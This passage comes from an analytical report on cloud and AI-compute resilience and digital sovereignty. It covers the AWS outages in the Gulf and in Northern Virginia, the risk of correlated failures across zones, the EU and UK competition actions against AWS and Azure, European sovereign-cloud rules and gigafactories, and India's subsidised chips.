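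In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main facility in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Thubron found no independent confirmation of the claim (*Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026), and Amazon's cloud region there was already offline.

On 15 September AWS said it could not restore resources and data held only in zone 2 of the UAE region. It was still working on the other two zones. AWS described zone 1 as affected too, without giving a reason, although that zone had worked normally in early March. AWS also could not restore anything held only in the Bahrain region, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

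### Northern Virginia, October 2025

The Northern Virginia outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, when DynamoDB lost its entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how this happened.

One program regularly drew up a new plan for which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, each in a different zone, wrote the latest plan into DNS. That night one copy was unusually delayed and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy, which was deleting outdated plans, then removed the old plan while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's DNS entry empty, and engineers had to repair it by hand.

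AWS had put the three copies in different zones so that the system would keep working if one was lost. But all three changed the same DNS entry, so a mistake by one affected the whole region.

The engineers restored the entry in just over two and a half hours, but the main effects of the outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, until 2:20 p.m. the next day. The system that manages AWS's physical servers depends on DynamoDB, and it collapsed under the backlog when the database came back. AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Servers that were already running kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones until that afternoon.

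The outage also affected software containers, login services and Amazon's call-centre product, where some callers heard busy tones. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. However, some users of Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, could not log in for about an hour and a half in any region, because their logins relied on Northern Virginia. A second region is therefore not fully independent if it relies on a service that runs only in the first.

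AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it. According to InfoQ (2025), customers debated whether to use several regions or leave the public cloud. A small company might reasonably accept the risk of a short outage like this.

### Lost data and lost computing power

The two emergencies differed most in what happened to customers' data.

| Event | Stored data | Computing power |
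|---|---|---|
| UAE, from March 2026 | AWS could not restore data held only in zone 2 | region unreliable for months |
| Bahrain, from March 2026 | AWS could not restore data held only in the region | whole region unavailable from April |
| Northern Virginia, October 2025 | AWS reported no permanent loss | running servers unharmed, new ones hard to start for about 14 hours |
| Tokyo, November 2026 | AWS reported no loss | new servers hard to start, mostly in one zone, for almost six hours |

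Customers can replace lost computing power by renting other servers, if any are available, but they cannot recover lost data unless a copy exists somewhere else. After the Gulf strikes, a bank with a backup in Europe but no spare servers would have been offline for a time. If it had instead kept all its records in Bahrain, it could have lost them, even with plenty of spare servers.

### Why a second zone may add little

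Suppose that each zone has a 1% chance of a long failure in any given year. If zones fail independently, the chance that two particular zones fail in the same year is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each zone's risk comes from causes that disable every zone in the region, such as a war or a fault in shared software. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.1%, and each zone has a 0.9% chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance of losing both becomes

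0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or 1 in 925

That is about eleven times as likely as in the independent case, although each zone on its own is as reliable as before.

| Yearly chance of losing | Independent zones | A tenth of the risk shared | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| both of two zones | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 200 |
| all of three zones | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

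A third zone makes a huge difference if zones fail independently and almost none if they share much of their risk. The percentages are assumptions, but the Gulf strikes suggest that the shared part can be large. At 1% a year, the chance that either of the two remaining UAE zones would fail by coincidence within 17 hours of the first is

2 × 0.01 × 17 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.00004, or 1 in 26,000

A backup in a neighbouring country can face the same risk. A customer who stored data in a single zone of the UAE region, zone 2, and backed it up in Bahrain could have lost both copies. AWS recommended restoring systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

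### AI data centres near a conflict

Developers can cheaply keep a copy of an AI model elsewhere, because the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte and fit on a single disk. Replacing the chips is far harder. By Epoch AI's figures, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would cost roughly $7.6 billion. A developer that lost its chips there could resume training from a copy saved abroad, but it would first have to find replacements during a shortage.

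A host country has fewer options than a developer. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that a large cloud company can move work to its data centres in other countries, while a state that runs its own infrastructure may have nowhere to move it. If the law also requires data to stay in the country, a foreign cloud company cannot legally help, even if it has spare capacity abroad.

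Ties to the United States can also make a data centre a target. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit Amazon in Bahrain because it helped provide intelligence to the US military. Before the April strikes they named 18 companies as targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft and G42. Iran also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus, near Al Dhafra Air Base, where US troops are stationed. These statements are partly propaganda, but they suggest that the partnership that brought American chips to the UAE also put those chips in more danger.

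Spreading the campus over several sites, as Reuters' sources expect, would limit the damage from one strike. But Amazon's UAE zones were already separate sites, and Iran hit two of them. Spreading out would also protect everyday services better than a large training cluster, whose chips need to be close together.

### What has changed since March

Insurers quickly raised the price of war-risk cover for Gulf property from well under 1% of the property's value in peacetime to 6–8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. At those rates, cover for the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would cost $460 million to $610 million, if insurers would cover that much.

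Standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war, and many Gulf businesses had dropped separate war cover to save money. A hotel in Dubai that caught fire early in the war was insured against terrorism and sabotage, but not war. Larger general insurance programmes for data centres may leave the same gap. Baxtel reports that the broker Aon's programme now includes up to $1 billion of terrorism cover, which would not necessarily pay for an attack by a state.

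Customers who lose access to undamaged equipment may also have to argue over whether their insurance covers the loss. McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* explains that impairment can count as "physical loss or damage" under some property policies, depending on the wording and the governing law.

AWS waived its March charges in the UAE region and later suspended the relevant billing in both regions. It says it remains committed to both countries and is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE. Other companies continue to build in the region. The property firm JLL puts Middle Eastern data-centre capacity at about 1 gigawatt, with another 2.2 under construction, according to EnterpriseAM. Security consultants say advanced protection can account for up to 5% of construction costs. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* cites a Wall Street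 Journal report that OpenAI had not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus by September. The war may be one reason, but the report does not establish that.

Emirati officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. They may put facilities for highly sensitive data underground or inside mountains.

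Gulf governments have also discussed "digital embassies", servers in another country that are governed by their owner's laws. Estonia has kept copies of core government databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter the data centre without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet. Marks says it is a lot to ask a host to accept sensitive work on its territory that it could not inspect. He expects governments to agree on simpler emergency arrangements first.

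## How countries try to depend less on a few providers

After Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy and Amazon lost its data centres in the Gulf, governments had practical reasons to depend less on American cloud companies. The Dutch politician Reinier van Lanschot said of Europe's critical systems that "someone else can switch it off," according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

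A hospital that runs an AI model on a rented server depends on others at five layers: the company that makes the chips, the providers of the building and power, the operator that runs the machines, the country or countries whose law binds that operator, and the developers of the software and models. None of the remedies in the table changes all five.

| Measure | Chips | Buildings and power | Operator | Governing law | Software and models |
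|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK competition cases | | | easier to replace | | easier to combine |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | | faster permits | European for the most sensitive state data | EU law for the same data | |
| EU Chips Act 2.0 | support for European design and factories | | | | |
| EU "AI gigafactories" | | new sites in the EU | depends on the winning bids | depends on the operator | meant for training European models |
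| American company's sovereign cloud | | in Europe | separate European subsidiary | EU and US law | |
| American software run by a European company | | in Europe | European | mainly EU law | |
| India's subsidised chips | | in India | mostly Indian companies | Indian law | pays for Indian models |

Only one row has an entry under chips, and Chips Act 2.0 is still a proposal.

### The EU's case against Amazon and Microsoft

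The EU's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. A service normally qualifies if its owner is big enough and it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Those thresholds suit social networks better than cloud services, whose customers are mostly organisations. AWS and Microsoft's Azure did not meet them, so the European Commission would need other grounds to designate them as gatekeepers. In November 2025 it opened an investigation into each service and a third into whether the Act's duties suit cloud services, according to its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025).

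On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it was inclined to designate them. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives the reasons. AWS and Azure have been the two largest clouds in the EU for years, and their capacity and investment seem to have grown much faster than their competitors'. Customers find it expensive to leave. The Commission also thinks that a provider's AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure keep much of the new demand for themselves.

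AWS has 30% of the European cloud market and Azure 25%, according to Commission data in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Amazon replied that the Digital Markets Act would harm Europe's competitiveness, and Microsoft said the Commission had overlooked Google's growing cloud and its Gemini models (Maruccia, *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*). Microsoft's objection is weak for ordinary cloud services, where Google is a distant third, but stronger for AI, because Google owns more AI compute than any other company and the case does not cover its cloud.

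Designation would limit how far the companies may favour their own products, and would require them to make their services work with others and let customers take their data elsewhere (Foo, in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech “gatekeeper” rules*). The companies would have six months to comply. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, though the three imposed so far have been much smaller: €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google.

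The Commission had planned to decide in November, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. By early December it had not announced a decision, but two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect designation within weeks. They also mentioned extra conditions but gave no details, according to tradingcenter.it's *Amazon e Microsoft, Reuters anticipa nuovi vincoli UE*. President Trump objects to the Act, which has complicated trade talks between the EU and the United States.

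None of the duties reported so far concerns how a provider divides scarce chips among its customers. A start-up that cannot get chips from Azure would gain the right to move its data to AWS, where chips may be just as scarce. The third investigation could lead to new duties for cloud services, but the Commission has not announced its conclusions.

### Britain finds a problem and accepts promises

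Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a more detailed diagnosis in July 2025. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). In basic infrastructure, such as servers and storage, Microsoft and AWS each had 30 to 40% of sales in Britain and the European Economic Area. Google had 5 to 10%. On the concentration index used earlier for chip owners, the two leaders alone add up to between

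30² + 30² = 1,800 and 40² + 40² = 3,200

Even the lower figure reaches the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. Ownership of AI chips worldwide scored at most about 1,360, so the European market for renting ordinary servers is more concentrated.

Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Some are no doubt content, but the CMA also found obstacles to switching. Providers charge "egress fees" for moving data out of their clouds. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, and staff trained on one need time to learn another. Microsoft also charges AWS and Google more for some of its software than it charges some customers of its own cloud. As an illustration of what weak competition could cost, the CMA calculated that prices 5% too high would add about £500 million a year to British bills, but it did not estimate the actual overcharge.

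The CMA was less worried about AI. In July 2025 it thought that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services. Few customers rented AI chips, and most were model developers. It also decided that minimum-spending contracts in their current form were not harming competition, although such contracts now commit Anthropic to three clouds for years. Eleven months later, the European Commission gave AI much more weight. The market may have changed by then, but the two regulators were also asking different questions.

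The panel that ran the British investigation wanted the CMA's board to consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. It called this the only remedy that could deal with the whole problem. In March 2026 the board chose voluntary steps instead. Under the terms in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies will

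- drop egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who are switching
- lower the fees for customers who use several clouds at once
- connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's
- take requests from customers and competitors who need their systems to work together

Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) presents the changes as help for customers who want to run their work "in the clouds of their choice". Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026) points out that the CMA's board departed from its own panel's advice and that critics doubt whether the regulator is doing enough. The board defends its approach as faster, and it can still open a formal investigation. It opened one into Microsoft's business software because it saw no material progress on the licence prices.

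In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for software that includes Windows, Office and its database and security products. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). The case could also help AWS and Google, because the CMA proposes to treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity" that Microsoft can distort through its software (Macfarlanes, *Windows Of Opportunity*, 2026).

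The CMA says AWS and Microsoft have made meaningful improvements in cloud services but that more can be done. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), it began asking developers on 19 November about two practical obstacles: how each cloud controls who may log in and what they may do, and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. The next update is due in spring 2027.

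### How much easier switching would help

An article on tradingcenter.it describes a hypothetical company that pays €120,000 a year for its cloud and gets an equivalent offer for €108,000. If moving costs €30,000, the company needs two and a half years to recover the money, but only a year and a half if easier switching cuts the cost to €18,000. More companies would then move, and others could bargain by threatening to move.

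Egress fees are only part of the cost of switching cloud providers. OVHcloud, a French provider, told the CMA that technical barriers were the most important obstacle because overcoming them takes so much labour. AI agents that rewrite software for another cloud may reduce this labour, and both AWS and Microsoft now offer such tools. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans switching charges, so designation there will matter most for the technical barriers.

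Competition law costs governments little and protects customers against price rises and poor service. But it adds no computing power, and a customer leaving Azure would most likely move to another American company, which would also be subject to US sanctions orders.

### Sorting government data in four levels

Three American companies hold over 70% of the EU's cloud market, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. European providers have 13%, according to a study for the European Parliament cited in digital-magazin.de's *Cloud*. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would use government contracts to build up European suppliers. The act defines four levels of sovereignty for cloud services, and *Cloud* reports how much government data the Commission expects to fall under each.

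| Level | Main requirement | Expected share of government data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | data stays in European data centres | 70% |
| 2 | no non-EU state can shut the service down remotely | 20% |
| 3 | provider based and controlled in the EU, staff with European nationality | 9% |
| 4 | further conditions, including on hardware | about 1% |

An ordinary AWS region in Frankfurt could presumably meet the first level. American companies might reach the second with a separate European operation, so up to 90% of government data could stay with them. The share of data is a poor measure of its importance, since a tax authority's most sensitive files may take up very little space. But European providers need large contracts to grow, and they would be guaranteed only about a tenth of the data.

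Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect the law to preserve the status quo. The Commission describes dependence as a question of sovereignty, but the proposal treats it as a matter of information security. An agency would therefore have to show a security risk before it could prefer a European supplier, even if its concern was that three companies hold most of the market. Some non-EU companies object that the proposal is discriminatory, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

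Van Lanschot and the Spanish conservative Diego Solier, who lead the Parliament's work on the law, want to tighten it. In their draft report of November 2026, they propose one set of EU standards and accredited auditors, because they fear that providers would otherwise seek the label in whichever country makes it easiest to get. They would also require private companies in critical sectors such as energy and health to check which of their activities need level 2 or higher. *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, from the British technology trade body techUK, notes that this would cover only the critical activity, not the whole company. Van Lanschot says European firms are asking for customers rather than subsidies. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

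The proposal also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years through faster permits, which means growth of 17 to 25% a year. AI compute worldwide grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, partly because each new chip does more work per megawatt, so the EU's share of that compute could fall even if it met the target. The proposal does not restrict who may build the data centres, and the European Pirate Party warns that this could strengthen the large American companies.

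### What US law can reach in a sovereign cloud

American providers sell "sovereign" clouds in Europe. Amazon opened one in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026. A German subsidiary runs it with staff who live in the EU, and Amazon says the cloud could keep working if it lost its connection to the rest of AWS. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which offers Microsoft's cloud services, and the defence company Thales controls S3NS, which offers Google's.

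The US CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges American providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it, if a court issues the right order. A legal opinion from the University of Cologne for Germany's interior ministry found that this includes data in EU data centres, according to *Cloud*. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director said under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never get French citizens' data without France's consent.

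Nobody can be sure whether a US order to Amazon would reach data held by its German subsidiary until a court decides such a case. Amazon can argue that its American staff have no access to the data, but a US court might find that the parent controls the data because it owns the subsidiary. An order to Microsoft or Google should not reach data held by Bleu or S3NS, provided the American company has no access to the machines.

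Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys, so that a provider has only unreadable files to hand over. This works well for stored data, but a server running an AI model normally has to decrypt the data it processes. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can protect data during processing, but the customer then has to trust Nvidia to vouch for the chip.

An order to stop a service works differently from an order to hand over data. The US government could forbid an American parent company from supporting its European subsidiary, or forbid Microsoft from sending Bleu new software. Neither cloud would necessarily stop working that day, but without security updates, either one would become riskier to run every month. A European provider that uses open-source software avoids this problem, since its engineers can maintain the code themselves.

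Even a European-owned provider such as OVHcloud remains subject to US export rules if it uses American chips. If it rented more than a few hundred advanced chips to a Chinese company, it or its supplier could need a licence under BIS's rule of November 2026.

### Europe's gigafactories

The Commission announced plans in February 2025 for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training the most advanced models. It opened the formal call for bids on 30 July 2026 and hopes to raise €20 billion from the EU, member states and private investors, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). The call was still open in the autumn, so the Commission had not yet chosen any sites.

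At the exchange rate of October 2026, €20 billion is about $22.5 billion. Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt and Abilene's power use per H100e give

22.5 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.59 gigawatts

590,000,000 ÷ 809 ≈ 730,000 H100e

A single American campus, Abilene, added about 764,000 H100 equivalents between March and November 2026. All the gigafactories together would have slightly less compute than that, and the Commission plans to spread them across several countries.

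They could still matter to European users. At the end of 2025 the EU had under 5% of the world's AI compute, or at most 1 million H100e, so 730,000 more would be a large increase. It would also be enough for frontier training. A site with a fifth of the chips, running at a third of their peak rate, would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. But the sites' operators would have to buy nearly all the chips from American companies, since the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for advanced chips.

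The Commission seems less committed to training frontier models than it was in 2025. Its special envoy for industrial AI, Siemens' chairman Jim Hagemann Snabe, has argued for putting less effort into Europe's own frontier models and more into using AI in industry. If the Commission follows that advice, it may want many medium-sized sites for running models rather than a few huge ones for training them.

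### India's subsidised chips

India subsidises access to privately run chips instead of building public data centres. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, private companies such as Yotta and Tata Communications offer chips through a government portal. The government covers up to 40% of the cost for approved start-ups, universities and researchers. By late 2025 the mission had signed up about 38,000 chips, mostly designed by American companies, at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 (roughly 75 US cents) an hour, while commercial clouds commonly charged two dollars or more an hour for an Nvidia H100.

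The largest early award went to Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up that the government chose in April 2025 to build a language model for India. It received 4,096 H100s for six months:

4,096 × 24 × 183 ≈ 18 million chip-hours

A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 42 million chip-hours at a third of peak speed. At that rate, Sarvam's chips could have done about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, probably at least twice as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That is an upper limit for a training run, because developers also use chip time for experiments and failed runs. Other recipients include Soket AI, Gnani AI and BharatGen, a university consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

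Subsidies let the government start quickly, because the companies find the buildings and power. The government also avoids owning chips that lose value, but it has to choose who gets the subsidised computing time. Giving thousands of chips to a national champion leaves fewer for universities, and a government committee may be no better than Microsoft or Amazon at choosing deserving start-ups. However, the government answers to voters and has no AI model of its own to protect from competitors.

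Europe has a shared public scheme of similar size. JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The EU and Germany paid for it, and researchers from many European countries can apply for time on it.

| Scheme | H100e | Compared with Abilene in November 2026 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 100% | $31.2 billion |
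| EU gigafactories, all planned sites | 730,000 | 72% | €20 billion |
| India's subsidised chips, late 2025 | at most about 38,000 | 4% | part of the $1.2 billion mission |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 2% | €500 million, including operation |

The Indian figure is an overestimate because it is calculated as if every chip were an H100, and the pool includes weaker models. Both small schemes suit universities and start-ups well, but neither could support the everyday AI use of a large country.

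### If Washington withheld new chips

Washington would have to write a new rule before it could withhold chips from countries such as Germany or France. That is conceivable, given the worldwide licence requirement it drafted in early 2026 and then withdrew. Existing chips would keep running. Their owners would lose ground quickly, though, if the world's compute went on growing 2.6 times a year. A country with a frozen fleet would keep

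1 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 38% of its share after one year, and 1 ÷ 2.6² ≈ 15% after two

The Diffusion Rule gives India an example of what a limit might look like. If the national scheme had bought all its 38,000 chips under the rule's quota of 49,900 H100s, it would have used about three quarters of the quota.

None of the remedies would replace the missing chips soon. Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. Under Chips Act 2.0, the EU would support chip design, speed up permits for factories and monitor supply, but a new factory takes years to build, and Europe makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors of any kind. The EU could retaliate by blocking exports from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The factories that supply Nvidia depend on these machines. Blocking them would eventually reduce the supply of chips to everyone, including Europe,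 so the threat is useful mainly for discouraging Washington from acting in the first place.

### Several suppliers or self-sufficiency

Some Europeans think full independence is the wrong goal. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said Europe does not need to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most value from it. She still wanted Europe to have its own computing capacity, mainly for national security. Solier, the Spanish co-author of the Parliament's draft, says sovereignty means being able to "act, compete and choose", not closing Europe off.

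The economic case for this view is good. To raise its share of the world's AI compute from 5% to 15%, the EU would have needed another 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. At Abilene's prices, that would cost about $61 billion, nearly three times the gigafactory budget, and the chips would still be American. European chips would cost even more and would probably be slower for years. A manufacturer that wants AI to find faults on its production line gains little from this spending if it can rent the same service from three competing companies.

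Having several suppliers also protects well against the most ordinary problems. A customer with two clouds can survive an outage at one, refuse a price rise, or keep working if one provider drops it under its terms of service. But suppliers can share a risk, which also made a second data-centre zone in the Gulf less useful than it looked. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are all subject to the US government, so a single decision in Washington could affect a ministry's work on all three.

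A government could cover much of that remaining risk with a reserve it controls. Suppose it kept 10,000 H100e for hospitals, the power grid and the tax office, run by a domestic company on open-source software, with copies of open-weight models. At Abilene's cost per H100e, the reserve would cost about $300 million, just over 1% of the gigafactory budget. The government could rent out most of the capacity in normal times. It would also have to practise moving services onto the reserve, because an untested backup may fail when people need it. The chips would be out of date after perhaps five years, and the government would probably have to buy replacements from Nvidia or another American company.
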